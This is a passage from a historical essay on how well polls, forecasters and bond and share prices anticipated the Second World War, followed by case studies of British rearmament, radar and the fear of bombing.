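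The number doubled, but the pollsters had changed the question. *Public Opinion On U.S. Neutrality & Defense*, a collection of Gallup results, shows that in January 1937 Gallup asked whether the United States could stay out of another general European war, and 62 per cent thought it could. A person might believe that the country could stay out and still expect it to go in. The early 1939 question was about a war between any big European countries, while the summer one specified a war of England and France against Germany and Italy. Since most Americans sympathised with England and France, the new wording may account for part of the rise from 58 to 76 per cent.

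The 76 per cent also excludes respondents who had no opinion. Teaching American History's *Gallup Polls, January 1940–January 1941* explains that Gallup sometimes counted such respondents in his percentages and sometimes left them out. With them included, 57 per cent expected the United States to be drawn in, 18 per cent did not and 25 per cent had no opinion.

Leaving out respondents who don't choose a side can make a majority look much larger. When a British poll asked which side people would want to win a war between Germany and Russia, 59 per cent chose Russia and 10 per cent Germany. Gallup's American institute published the result as 85 to 15. Those figures are also correct, because 59 is about 85 per cent of the 69 per cent who chose a side, but they leave out nearly a third of the sample.

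The majority of August 1939 turned out to be right, but only 27 months later, when the United States entered the war in December 1941 after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on the United States. The reasons people gave in the poll were sympathy with Britain and France, dislike of the Nazi and Fascist regimes, trade, and fear that the democracies would lose, and none of them involved Japan. The question also set no deadline. In 1945, University of Denver pollsters asked Americans whether they expected another war within 25 years, and 36 per cent did, according to TIME's *59% Somber*.

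### Who was in the sample

Modern pollsters try to give every adult a known chance of selection. Gallup used quotas. He told his interviewers how many people of each kind to find, and they picked the individuals. His main interest was predicting elections, so he set the quotas to match the people who usually voted. Berinsky and colleagues compared a Gallup sample from December 1940 with that year's census:

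| Group | Share of adults in the census | Share of the Gallup sample |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 33% |
| Black Americans | 9% | 3% |
| Southerners | 25% | 12% |
| People with some college education | About 11% | Almost 30% in a typical sample |

The first three gaps were deliberate. The fourth arose because interviewers preferred safe districts and approachable people, and education was not one of the quotas.

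We can estimate how much some of the sample's imbalances affected the results of the war questions. In May 1939, 36 per cent of women and 29 per cent of men expected a European war that year. Giving the sexes equal weight produces 32.5 per cent, compared with the published 32. In January, 61 per cent of Southerners thought America would be drawn in, compared with 55 to 57 per cent in the other regions, so doubling Southerners' weight would add less than a point. The surplus of college graduates is harder to correct for, because they may have followed the European news more closely than other people.

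Berinsky and colleagues found much the same when they reweighted answers on whether every able-bodied man should serve in the forces. Southerners were more supportive of military action than other Americans and women were less supportive, and since the polls had too few of both, the errors cancelled out. The correction never moved the total by more than half a point, though it raised the Democratic share in party loyalty by an average of four points. In both cases the corrected and uncorrected figures rose and fell together, so the movement from 44 to 51 to 32 is more trustworthy than any of the three numbers on its own.

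Poll percentages can be checked against election results. According to the American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946), Gallup's forecasts of the presidential vote were off by 6 percentage points in 1936 and 4.5 in 1940. An error of that size in March 1939 polling would make it impossible to tell whether a majority of Americans expected war.

### Britain and France after Munich

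Gallup's British affiliate, under Henry Durant, began publishing in the *News Chronicle* in October 1938, about two weeks after the Munich agreement. The Archive of Market and Social Research reports that its samples supposedly always exceeded 2,000 people and that more than 90 per cent of those approached agreed to answer.

The first survey is usually quoted for public satisfaction with Neville Chamberlain as prime minister, but the sources disagree on the figure. The archive has 51 per cent satisfied. Caquet (2019), in *How the British and French Saw the 1938 Munich Appeasement*, has 57 per cent satisfied, 33 dissatisfied and 10 undecided, and TIME also printed 57 that autumn. One of the accounts may be garbled. The 57 would match the archive's 51 if it left out a tenth of the sample who had no opinion, but Caquet's three figures include the undecided and add up to 100.

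People could approve of Chamberlain and still doubt that peace would last. In the same survey, 72 per cent of respondents wanted more spending on rearmament. A French poll that month found 57 per cent support for Édouard Daladier, the prime minister who had signed for France, but 70 per cent wanted the country to resist any further demand from Hitler. In TIME's report, 59 per cent of Americans favoured Chamberlain's policy, but only 30 per cent thought the peace he had brought home was permanent.

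A *News Chronicle* poll taken after Munich tested British expectations more directly, and 86 per cent did not believe Hitler's assurance that he had no more territorial ambitions in Europe. Sir Walter Layton, who ran the paper, did not publish the result. Hitler occupied Prague within five months, which made this the most accurate forecast in the British series.

Mass-Observation, a research group founded in 1937, asked volunteers to keep diaries and sent observers to question people and write down what they overheard. Caquet cites its count for 20 September 1938, ten days before the Munich agreement and just after Chamberlain's first meeting with Hitler. Forty per cent of those counted were "indignantly anti-Chamberlain" and 22 per cent supported him.

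Comparing that with the October poll suggests an enormous swing in Chamberlain's favour, but the two methods reached different people, and Caquet warns that Mass-Observation's figures are statistically weaker. Some swing is still likely. Caquet attributes much of the enthusiasm to relief that war had not come. The 20,000 letters and telegrams thanking Chamberlain fit that explanation, though the people who sent them were not a representative sample of the country.

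### Do people predict what they want?

In 1938 two psychologists published studies of how people forecast public events in the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*. In one, "The major determinants of the prediction of social events", Douglas McGregor compared what students predicted with what they wanted. He concluded that wishes influence a prediction most when the evidence is ambiguous and the outcome matters to the person making it.

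Gallup's figures allow a rough test of McGregor's idea. In April 1939 interviewers asked which party would win the 1940 presidential election. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats expected the Democrats to win, compared with only 17 per cent of Republicans. The election was nineteen months away, nobody knew who the candidates would be, and voters cared about the result, so McGregor would have expected such a gap. Wishing may not explain all of it, since Democrats also tended to know other Democrats.

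Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on whether America would be drawn into a European war, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans expecting it. This does not show that wishes had no influence on their forecasts, because both parties wanted the same outcome.

In a single survey in late March, 58 per cent expected the United States to be drawn into war, but only 16 per cent wanted to send the army and navy abroad to help England and France. Even if everyone who wanted to send forces also expected American involvement, at least about four in ten Americans expected a war that they did not want to fight. TIME's *Who's for War* had described the same contrast in the January figures. Women were also more opposed than men to sending troops, by 88 to 81 per cent in early September, and in the May poll they had been more likely than men to expect a European war. If feelings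 shaped their answers, fear seems a more likely influence than hope.

Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, published the other study, "The prediction of social events", for which he collected forecasts from people in different walks of life. Science News probably reported on this study in *World War, Downfall of Nazis Predicted in Princeton Poll* (1938), which appeared on 23 April, six weeks after Hitler annexed Austria.

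Both predictions in that headline came true: world war began within sixteen months, and the Nazis fell within seven years. The forecast of war is more impressive because nearly everyone wanted to avoid one, so wishful thinking cannot explain it. Most Americans disliked the Nazis, so McGregor's theory would lead us to discount the forecast of their fall, at least a little. In an interview the following year, Trotsky also predicted an unwelcome war and a welcome collapse, and he was wrong about the collapse.

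In October 1938, a month after Munich, Orson Welles broadcast a radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about invaders from Mars, in the form of news bulletins. Some listeners panicked. Cantril interviewed many of them for *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), and several had assumed that the invaders were really Germans.

### Checking forecasts ten years later

The polls of 1939 covered a few months, but Toch (1958), in *Perception of Future Events*, examined ten-year forecasts. In 1942 a group of professional and public people had predicted what the world would be like in 1952. Toch compared their predictions with what happened to learn what made some forecasters successful.

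The forecasters wrote down their answers in advance for a fixed date, so the design avoids the main faults of the anthologies and does not depend on anyone's memory.

It is still hard to learn from such a study who has good judgement. Most questions about 1952 depended on who won the war, so a person who got that one right was more likely to get the others right, and ten correct answers might amount to two or three separate successes. Luck matters as well. If a hundred people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, five or six of them would, on average, get at least eight right, and a researcher could then find something they had in common. Researchers can guard against this by having the same people forecast again and checking whether those who did best in the first round also do better than the rest in the second.

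## What bond and share prices show

Economists have used interwar bond and share prices as a record of what people expected, on the theory that investors with money at stake had reason to think hard. When war came in 1939, a Swiss saver who held German government bonds lost more than a third of their value, while an American who had told a Gallup interviewer in March that there would be no war that year lost nothing. Central banks and newspapers also printed these prices at the time, so hindsight could not alter them. But nobody in the 1930s traded a contract on the outbreak of war, so economists have to infer what investors expected from the prices of other assets.

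### From a price to a probability

Suppose a government bond will pay £100 in a year. If peace were certain, it would be worth £96 today, because buyers want some interest. If war were certain it would be worth £56, because the government might pay late or not at all. It trades at £88. If investors price the bond at its average value and *p* is the chance of war, then

88 = 96(1 − *p*) + 56*p*, so *p* = (96 − 88)/(96 − 56) = 8/40, or 20 per cent.

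A buyer at £88 earns 13.6 per cent if the government pays, compared with 4.2 per cent at £96. The difference of about 9.5 percentage points is the war-risk premium, the extra yield investors demand for holding an asset that war would damage.

The market supplies only one of the three numbers in this calculation, and the other two are guesses that greatly affect the result. If war would cut the bond to £76 instead of £56, the same price of £88 implies a 40 per cent chance of war. The price reflects only the chance of war multiplied by the loss it would cause. The estimate also covers the whole period until the bond matures, so for a bond due in 1956 it includes any war that might break out before then.

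Risk aversion distorts the result too. Most people would rather lose £40 in a good year than in a terrible one, so they pay less for a bond that fails in wartime. If a pound is worth *m* times as much to investors in war as in peace, the odds they actually put on war are the implied odds divided by *m*. An implied chance of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. If *m* is 2, the odds fall to 1 to 8, so investors who pay £88 think war only 11 per cent likely.

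Interest rates cause a different error. If rates have risen and the bond would now be worth only £92 in peace, then £88 implies a chance of 4/36, or 11 per cent, and an analyst who still uses £96 will mistake the effect of higher rates for a war scare. A government can also hide a scare by buying its own bonds. Ferguson (2008) recounts in *Earning from History?* that controls on the capital market helped to bring down British long-term yields during the Second World War, when the country was in more danger than at any time in the previous century.

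Capital controls, which restrict the movement of money across borders, make the same asset trade at different prices at home and abroad. Investors inside the country cannot easily sell and move their money out, while foreign investors worry that they will not get theirs out even in peacetime. Germany repeatedly tightened its controls from 1931, so the price of a German bond abroad depended on its currency rules as well as on the chance of war.

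### Breaks in the price of government bonds

Switzerland interfered little with its bond market, apart from closing the exchange for two months in 1940. Frey and Kucher (2000), in *History as Reflected in Capital Markets*, collected monthly prices from that market for the government bonds of Germany, Austria, France, Belgium and Switzerland. The Swiss series runs from 1928 to 1948 and the others start in December 1933. All the bonds paid in Swiss francs, so a fall in the mark or the French franc did not reduce what holders were owed.

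Frey and Kucher looked for the months when prices shifted without first deciding which events should have shifted them. They took 36 months of prices for one country and predicted each month's price from the previous month's price and an index of all government bonds traded in Zurich. They then tested whether the average had jumped in the middle of the period, moved the 36-month period forward by a month and tested again. Where the evidence for a jump peaked, they tried each possible month and kept the one that fitted best. They looked for a matching event only after they had chosen the month.

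Including the index removes the effect of anything that moves all bonds together, such as a change in interest rates. It also removes any fear of war that affected all the bonds equally, so they ran a second test on the index itself.

| Month of the break | Bonds | Change | Event that Frey and Kucher matched to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1933 | Swiss | −4% | Hitler's dictatorship |
| March 1935 | Swiss; all bonds | −6%; −6% | German conscription |
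| May 1936 | French | −4% | The Rhineland |
| July 1936 | German | +8% | The Berlin Olympics |
| September 1936 | Swiss | +7% | The Berlin Olympics |
| October 1936 | All bonds | +2% | Devaluation of the Swiss franc |
| September 1937 | Belgian | −3% | None found |
| March 1938 | Austrian | −46% | Annexation by Germany |
| February 1939 | All bonds | −8% | The occupation of Prague |
| March 1939 | German | −17% | The occupation of Prague |
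| August to October 1939 | German; Austrian; French; Belgian; Swiss; all bonds | −39%; −46%; −25%; −10%; +3%; −26% | The outbreak of war |

The dates come from a statistical test, but the researchers chose the events in the last column, and some look doubtful. German troops entered the Rhineland on 7 March 1936, two months before the break in French bonds. In May a left-wing alliance won the French election, which could have worried bondholders just as much. The Swiss government devalued the franc at the end of September 1936, so the jump in Swiss bonds that month probably owes more to the devaluation than to the Olympics.

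German bond prices are hard to read as forecasts of war. They fell steeply from 1933 to 1935, when investors feared that the Nazis would default on foreign debts, which could happen without a war. In 1937 and 1938 they partly recovered. Frey and Kucher attribute the recovery to the rearmament boom. Unemployment fell sharply, and foreign debt shrank from 18.7 to 5.4 per cent of all German government debt, so foreign creditors looked more likely to get their interest. Spending that prepared Germany for war thus made its bonds more attractive. Prices fell again from the middle of 1938.

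Austrian bonds rose from 1933 to 1937, while Germany rearmed. They started falling in early 1938 and had lost 46 per cent by the annexation in March. Investors feared Germany's currency controls, which now applied to Austrian debt. Germany formally took over that debt, but Austrian bonds traded well below German ones until mid-1944. The fall shows how creditors judged the loss of Austria's independence, but it is weak evidence of whether they expected a European war.

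The outbreak of war was the only event that caused a break in all five countries' bonds. Bonds fell on both sides, so investors were not simply picking a winner. Neutral Belgium's bonds also fell, while Swiss bonds rose a little as investors sought safety. *World War II as reflected on capital markets* (Frey and Kucher, 2000), a shorter account of the same work, compares the breaks with a list of famous events. No event on the list before September 1939 matched a break in more than two of the five countries.

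The two German breaks of 1939 give a rough estimate of how likely investors thought war was after the occupation of Prague. If the price before the occupation is set at 100, a fall of 17 per cent takes it to 83, and a further 39 per cent takes it to about 51. If 100 was the price in peace and 51 the price in war, then at 83 investors put the chance of war at 17/49, or about a third. The true figure was probably higher, because bonds had been falling since mid-1938 and the price before Prague must already have reflected some risk of war. The estimate also ignores any drift in prices between March and September.

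Nobody recorded who the buyers and sellers were. Tax receipts show that trade in foreign government bonds on the Swiss exchanges shrank by about four-fifths between 1937 and 1943, so the later prices came from far fewer deals.

### Did the Nordic countries feel safe?

Most historians of Denmark, Norway and Sweden say that few people there felt threatened before Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940. By one account, when sirens woke people in Oslo that night, they grumbled because they thought it was another drill. In *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments*, Waldenström and Frey (2006) compared the work of nineteen Nordic historians with government bond yields in Copenhagen, Oslo, Helsinki and Stockholm from 1938 to 1940. They too used a statistical test to date the breaks in yields. The table gives the rise in average yield at each break, in percentage points.

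| Bonds and market | German–Soviet pact and outbreak of war | Soviet attack on Finland | German invasion of Denmark and Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, Copenhagen | 0.51, then 0.71 | No break | Trading stopped |
| Danish, Stockholm | 1.36 | 2.15 | 3.61 |
| Norwegian, Oslo | 0.38 | 0.48 | Trading stopped |
| Norwegian, Stockholm | 2.01 | 1.76 | 3.33 |
| Finnish, Helsinki | 0.62 | Trading stopped in October | No trading |
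| Finnish, Stockholm | 8.64 | 20.83 | No break |
| Swedish, Stockholm | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

The first break in Danish bond yields in Copenhagen came on 25 August 1939, two days after Germany and the Soviet Union signed their pact. Investors in Danish bonds were therefore worried more than seven months before the invasion, while historians describe a public that still felt safe. *Did nordic countries recognize the gathering storm of World War II?* (Waldenström and Frey, 2008), the published version of the study, concludes that the yields contradict part of the usual account. Before late August 1939, neither the yields nor the historians' accounts show much alarm, apart from a 0.4-point rise in Danish yields in Stockholm after Germany occupied Prague.

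Bond prices may not reflect what the public expected, because households held only about 6 per cent of Swedish government bonds in 1940. Waldenström and Frey guess that some 33,000 households owned any. A nearby war also hurts a neutral country's finances without an invasion, because trade shrinks and military spending rises. Swedish yields rose on three occasions, but no country attacked Sweden.

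Capital controls and borders make it harder to infer the chance of war from bond prices. After the Soviet attack on Finland, the yield on Norwegian bonds rose almost four times as much in Stockholm as in Oslo, although traders in both cities read much the same news. Waldenström attributes such gaps mainly to governments treating foreign creditors worse than their own citizens. An analyst could therefore reach quite different estimates of the chance of war for the same country in the same week, depending on which city's prices they used.

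Waldenström and Frey calculate the probabilities of war implied by bond yields. They divided the yield on each country's bonds in Stockholm just before the attack on that country by the peak yield just after. For Denmark, 7.5 per cent divided by 19 per cent gave a probability of about 40 per cent. They got 35 per cent for Finland and 54 per cent for Norway. The formula is wrong as it stands, because a Danish bond with an ordinary yield of 4 per cent would give a 21 per cent chance of war (4/19) even if nobody expected war.

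The method in the opening example avoids this fault. I assumed that in peace each bond would have traded at face value, and that its holders would be repaid in the last year of the loan. The Danish bond would then have been worth 68 at a yield of 7.5 per cent and 26 at 19 per cent, so the implied chance is (100 − 68)/(100 − 26), or 43 per cent. The same steps give 35 per cent for Finland and 50 per cent for Norway, so the published figures are nearly right. If the peak yields reflected a panic in the first days, the true chances were somewhat higher. These are serious probabilities, but they date from the last days before each attack, when Europe had already been at war for months.

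### London and New York before two wars

Ferguson used the financial press and market prices to compare the approach of the two world wars. Judging by the yields printed in *The Economist*, investors in London had very little warning in 1914. Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June, and Austria sent Serbia its ultimatum on 23 July.

| Government bond | Yield on 26 June 1914 | 24 July | 31 July |
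|---|---|---|---|
| British | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| French | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| German | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russian | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austrian | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

The day after the ultimatum, British bond yields were the same as two days before the murder, and only Austrian yields had moved much. The panic then unfolded over about a week. The London and New York stock exchanges both closed on 31 July. London reopened in January 1915, and New York resumed unrestricted trading in April. The pound rose from $4.88 on 23 July to $6.25 on 4 August as Europeans sold American assets and brought the money home.

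Ferguson argues that investors remembered this and behaved differently in the 1930s. German bonds fell in London almost from the day Hitler became chancellor, and French bonds from 1935. Polish bonds became more volatile in 1936 and Czechoslovak ones in 1938. Shares in Vickers, Britain's largest arms maker, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. Sterling slid against the dollar from February 1938, and the price of gold in London rose by 8 per cent that year. The Bank of England was losing gold and dollars more than eighteen months before the war. He concludes that investors were allowing for war at least a year before it began, and perhaps as much as three years before.

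These movements do not match what many bankers were saying. Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, said in 1935 that war was as remote as the millennium, and in January 1939 he did not think it likely that year, though he had secretly told his staff in 1936 to prepare for one. In 1937 Keynes, himself a seasoned investor, gave the prospect of a European war as an example of something for which there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability". He may have been right, but investors still had to decide what to pay for a Czechoslovak bond, and they acted as if they had estimated the probability of war.

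The economists who discussed Ferguson's paper doubted that he could separate the effect of war fears on prices from other influences. Hélène Rey called asset prices very noisy predictors of war at best. She pointed out that between March 2003 and March 2008 the futures price of wheat had risen by 314 per cent and that of copper by 413 per cent, without any sign of a world war. If such price moves also occur in a commodity boom, they are weak evidence of an approaching war. Barry Eichengreen wanted a model that allowed for interest rates, credit and growth, since any of them might outweigh the effect of a threat. Lawrence Summers noted that wartime exchange controls prevented British owners of German assets from selling freely. William Nordhaus objected that Ferguson had looked only at great wars, leaving out the rumours and border incidents that came to nothing. Choosing cases by their outcome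 distorts a study of prices, as it does a collection of past warnings.

If investors were moving their money to safety in America, foreigners' net holdings there should have grown. But by Ferguson's own figures, they shrank by just over $600 million between 1936 and 1938 and jumped only in 1939 and 1940. Bondholders also had other reasons to sell in the depression years, when many governments defaulted on their debts.

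### The rally after Munich

On 30 September 1938, when news of the Munich agreement reached London, the stock exchange opened half an hour early. *Business on 'Change* (1938), a cabled report in New Zealand's *Evening Post*, describes a wave of buying that returned prices to their pre-crisis level. The British government's War Loan reached about £102. German 7 per cent bonds rose by nine points and Czechoslovak 8 per cent bonds by eight. Prices had already risen sharply the day before.

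Czechoslovakia's bonds rose just after it lost its border districts and fortifications. To creditors, a smaller country at peace looked more likely to pay its interest than a larger one under attack. Anyone who took the rise as a sign that Czechoslovakia was secure would have been proved wrong within six months, when German troops entered Prague.

The size of the rally also indicates how frightened investors had been. Dividing the rise in price by the loss that war would cause gives the fall in their estimate of the chance of war. If war would have cost the holder of a German bond 40 points, as in the opening example, a rise of nine points implies that the estimate fell by 9/40, or about 22 percentage points. If war would have cost him 60 points, the estimate fell by 15 percentage points. Both falls are large for one day's trading, though relief may have pushed prices too high.

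Monthly data hide nearly all of this, because a slump and a recovery in the same month cancel out. Frey and Kucher found no break in any country's bonds in September or October 1938. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, followed shares and bonds in Poland, France, Britain and Sweden from early 1938, using month-end figures. They found a rally in France but none in British shares, and suspected that the monthly figures were the reason.

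Ferguson thinks the rally did little more than reverse the previous week's heavy selling, after which the longer slide resumed. Sterling kept falling and the Bank of England kept losing reserves. *The Economist* had warned on 1 October that the great crisis might only have been postponed, while the *Financial Times* welcomed the agreement. The fall in sterling fits *The Economist*'s view better. But if prices had collapsed because investors thought war was days away, a return to the old level still means that investors had changed their minds considerably.

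### Days ahead or years ahead

There is good evidence that investors reacted quickly to events, but this does not show that they foresaw them. The Copenhagen break of 25 August 1939 and the London rally both came within two days of the news, and Austrian and German bonds fell in the months when Germany took Vienna and Prague.

The evidence that investors foresaw the war years ahead is much weaker. If bond prices had already fully reflected the war, its outbreak would have changed them little. The bond in the earlier example is worth £96 in peace and £56 in war. If investors think war 80 per cent likely, it trades at £64 and loses 12.5 per cent when war breaks out. If they think war 20 per cent likely, it trades at £88 and loses 36 per cent. In September 1939 the index of all government bonds in Zurich fell by 26 per cent. We can't calculate the probability investors gave to war from that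 fall, since nobody knows what the real bonds would have been worth in a secure peace, but it rules out that they were sure of war.

There are two possible objections to this argument. First, Frey and Kucher (1999), in *Wars and Markets*, an earlier paper on German and Austrian bonds alone, note that investors tend to overreact to news. If so, prices may fall sharply even when most people expected the event. Second, investors may have expected a milder war.

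The French bonds in Ferguson's data slid in London from 1935, but French bonds in Zurich held fairly steady until the middle of 1938. The most likely reason for the difference is that France devalued in 1936 and the Zurich bonds paid in Swiss francs. Belgian and Austrian bonds rose strongly in Zurich for several years after 1933. Investors would hardly have bid up the debts of two of Germany's smaller neighbours if they had foreseen in 1935 that Germany would start a great war. The rise in Vickers shares is ambiguous, because an arms maker profits from rearmament whether or not war follows.

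The studies therefore support an estimate close to the shorter of Ferguson's two. Investors became worried around the time Germany annexed Austria, about eighteen months before the war, and their fear then rose and fell with events. Even in the final months they were far from certain that war was coming. Polish shares peaked in February 1939 and had lost only 23 per cent by the end of August, in inflation-adjusted dollars. French shares fell by 26 per cent, but only when war broke out.

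Białkowski and Ronn conclude that the Polish and French markets had "no inkling" of what defeat would mean. Prices alone do not separate the chance investors gave to war from the loss they expected if it came. A fall of 23 per cent could mean a 23 per cent chance of losing everything or a 58 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent. The second reading fits what Polish investors were being told. On 19 August the country's best-selling newspaper, the *Ilustrowany Kuryer Codzienny*, ran a headline about the overwhelming military superiority of the "Peace Bloc". The newspaper had every reason to keep spirits up, but a reader who believed the headline could have thought war very likely and still kept most of his shares.

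### Betting on one's own ruin

Even a pessimist may have no reason to sell his shares. He can profit from a bet on catastrophe only if he survives it and the other side can still pay him in money that buys things. If he expects none of this, he may as well keep his shares, and the price will not reflect his pessimism.

The factor *m* from the first example covers this case too. Risk aversion makes a pound worth more in wartime, but ruin makes it worth less. Suppose an investor expects a pound to be worth only a quarter as much to him in war as in peace, because he may be dead or the shops may be empty. The bond at £88 still gives implied odds of war of 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance, but dividing by a quarter shows that he thinks the odds are even. If he expects money to be worth nothing in war, *m* is zero and the bond trades at £96 however likely he thinks war is.

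Białkowski and Ronn count shares in occupied countries as worth nothing from the date of conquest. They argue that shares are valuable only if their owner can spend the proceeds, and that people who have lost their civil rights may lose their property at any time. Earlier researchers had assumed a 75 per cent loss if a market closed for good, and had spread the change in value evenly over the period of closure if it later reopened.

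Frey and Kucher pointed out in their earlier paper that a nation can disappear while its bonds survive. In their Swiss price data, for example, German bonds stood at 17 per cent of face value in December 1947 and at almost 100 per cent eight years later, after West Germany had resumed payment, though nobody compensated holders for missed interest. Both arguments are right, but about different people, because a banker in Zurich could wait for his money, while a shareholder in Warsaw, if he was still alive, had no stock market to return to until 1991.

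The objection is therefore stronger for some prices than for others. It barely applies to German bonds in Zurich or Danish bonds in Stockholm, whose owners mostly expected to survive a war and collect. It is strongest for Polish shares in Warsaw. London prices are in between. Investors there could buy gold, dollars or American shares, and the fall in sterling suggests that some did. But an investor who believed the official forecasts of 1937, with 600,000 dead in sixty days, might reasonably have wondered whether anyone would be left to trade with.

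Foreseeing the war did not guarantee a profit either. The experience of 1914 taught investors to prefer American shares to British ones. Between 1939 and 1948, after inflation and with dividends reinvested, American shares averaged 25 per cent above their 1938 level, while British shares averaged 50 per cent above it despite the bombing. A British investor who saw the war coming and moved his money to New York would on average have done better by keeping it in British shares.

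Ferguson's extreme case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war and prices barely moved. He thinks investors saw no point in hedging against a war that would leave nothing to hedge with. Białkowski and Ronn put the largest fall in American shares during the crisis at 4.7 per cent, and suggest that investors also lacked a safe asset to move into. Rey was not persuaded, and argued that people who really believed the world might end would spend their savings while they could. The fall in saving would be visible even if nobody could insure against the catastrophe. Neither Ferguson nor Białkowski and Ronn checked whether British or French households saved less in 1938 and 1939.

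## Case histories: what the warnings changed

Governments that acted on a fear of war had to find money, move troops or offend an ally, and they usually left minutes recording their reasons. From these, historians can often establish who received a warning, whether they believed it and what they did next. Historians cannot observe what would have happened without the warning, but they can partly make up for this in two ways. They can check the order of events, because a warning cannot have caused a decision that came before it. They can also compare the people who acted on the warning with others who faced the same situation but never heard it, or heard it and rejected it.

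### The 1934 report and the money

Neville Chamberlain, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, led the ministers who shifted the Defence Requirements Committee's programme of February 1934 from the army towards the air force. He thought voters would pay more willingly for protection against bombers than for another army in France. The table gives each service's spending in millions of pounds by financial year, starting in April. The last two rows include borrowed money.

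| Year from April | Navy | Army | Air force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 54 | 38 | 17 | 108 |
| 1934 | 57 | 40 | 18 | 114 |
| 1935 | 65 | 45 | 27 | 137 |
| 1936 | 81 | 55 | 50 | 186 |
| 1937 | 102 | 78 | 82 | 262 |
| 1938 | 127 | 122 | 134 | 383 |

The committee had asked for an extra £71 million over five years, or about £14 million a year. In the first year total spending rose by only £6 million. But over the five years the services spent about £542 million more than they would have at the 1933 rate, over seven times the committee's request, so most of the rise must have had other causes. Hitler announced conscription in March 1935, Italy invaded Ethiopia that October, and in 1937 Parliament let the government borrow up to £400 million for defence. If the committee had never met, Britain would probably still have begun serious rearmament in 1935 or 1936. The report had a clearer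 effect on where the money went. It gave Germany priority over Japan, and the ministers who rewrote it favoured the air force over the army.

In June 1934 A. P. Rowe, a scientific official at the Air Ministry, found that hardly any of its files on air defence dealt with science. He warned his chief that Britain would lose the next war unless scientists came up with something new. The ministry set up a small group under the chemist Henry Tizard, which asked the radio expert Robert Watson-Watt whether a radio beam could disable a pilot. He said it could not, but that radio waves might show where an aircraft was, and a test in February 1935 proved him right. By September 1939 a chain of radar stations covered the southern and eastern coasts, and Fighter Command, formed in 1936, had a system for using their reports to direct its aircraft. Rowe's warning reached people who could act on it, and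 the first experiments cost only about £10,000.

The Air Staff wanted to spend more on bombers, but in December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, pressed for fighters instead, partly because they were cheaper. As a result, Britain had more of the aircraft it needed in 1940.

These choices weakened the army. Until the fall of Prague, the government planned to send no more than two badly equipped divisions to a war on the Continent (Pischedda 2022, *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*). Within about a month of the Dutch scare of January 1939, ministers had agreed to equip the army to fight in Europe. After Prague they doubled the Territorial Army, the part-time reserve, and in April they introduced conscription. Five years of accurate advice had not brought about these changes, but a false alarm and a broken promise did so in three months. Many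 of the new units were still half-trained when Germany attacked France in May 1940.

### Fear of bombing

In his 1980 book *The Shadow of the Bomber*, the historian Uri Bialer asked how far British policymakers shared the public's fear of air attack. Airminded's 2005 review of the same name reports that they largely did. Bialer concluded that the fear had "a material influence on the making of both defence and foreign policy".

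The Cabinet minutes support him. On 22 March 1938, ten days after German troops entered Austria, ministers discussed whether to promise help to Czechoslovakia. The Chiefs of Staff had advised that nobody could save the country, and that Britain could at best liberate it by winning a long war, during which German aircraft would devastate British cities. The minutes, which Pischedda quotes, describe exposing people to constant bombing as "a responsibility that no Government ought to take". On 24 September, back from his second meeting with Hitler, Chamberlain told the Cabinet that he had flown home up the Thames, imagined a German bomber on the same course and asked himself what protection he could offer the thousands of homes below. Six days later he signed the Munich agreement.

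The bombing that ministers feared was very unlikely in 1938. Pischedda, drawing on the military historian Williamson Murray, explains that German doctrine used aircraft mainly to support the army, which would have been busy in Czechoslovakia and on the French border. German fighters also could not have reached Britain from German airfields, and unescorted bombers were easy to shoot down. That September General Hellmuth Felmy, whose command would have had to bomb Britain, reported that he lacked the means to do it decisively. Germany gained closer airfields by conquering France and Belgium in 1940, and Murray argues that the Czechoslovak weapons, factories and raw materials it had already taken helped it win those campaigns. If he is right, fear of bombing led ministers to accept a settlement that helped make serious bombing possible.

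It is hard to show that Britain would have stood firm over Czechoslovakia without the fear of bombing. The Chiefs of Staff insisted that Britain could not fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once, and, as HistoryNet recounts, they backed Chamberlain while rearmament went on. France was reluctant to fight for Czechoslovakia, its ally, and several of the Dominions were also reluctant to fight. A. J. P. Taylor believed that Chamberlain cared more about the rights of the Sudeten Germans than about air raids. History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* calls terror of bombing "one of the key influences" on appeasement, which is compatible with these other influences.

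When Britain declared war in 1939, the official forecast of bombing casualties was even worse than at Munich, because the Home Office had since raised its estimated casualty rate. This suggests that fear of bombing alone could not stop ministers from fighting. By then, Hitler's occupation of Prague had changed their view of him, and Britain had more modern fighters and more radar stations. Fear probably tipped the balance in 1938, when there were also other arguments against war.

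The same fear produced most of Britain's civil defence. During the Munich crisis local authorities handed out about 38 million gas masks. In the first days of September 1939 the government moved nearly one and a half million people, most of them children, out of the cities. Hospitals sent home about 140,000 patients within two days to make room for the expected wounded. Some of this did harm. The hospitals sent home thousands of people with tuberculosis, and the emptied beds stayed mostly unused for months. More than half of the evacuees had gone back to the cities by January 1940, eight months before the heavy raids began.

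No gas attack came, so the masks saved nobody directly, though they may have helped to deter one. The shelters and the hospital scheme were useful in 1940. The scheme also brought public and charitable hospitals under one national plan for the first time, and officials later drew on it in designing the National Health Service. *The Next War in the Air*, a history of the belief that bombers could knock a country out of a war with a single blow, calls that belief "a myth with consequences", and some of those consequences were good.

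### Keynes's book and the will to enforce the treaty

By 1924 Keynes's attack on the Treaty of Versailles, *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, had sold some 140,000 copies and appeared in eleven translations. Étienne Mantoux, who was killed in Bavaria nine days before the war in Europe ended, argued that the book had helped bring about the war that admirers praised Keynes for predicting.

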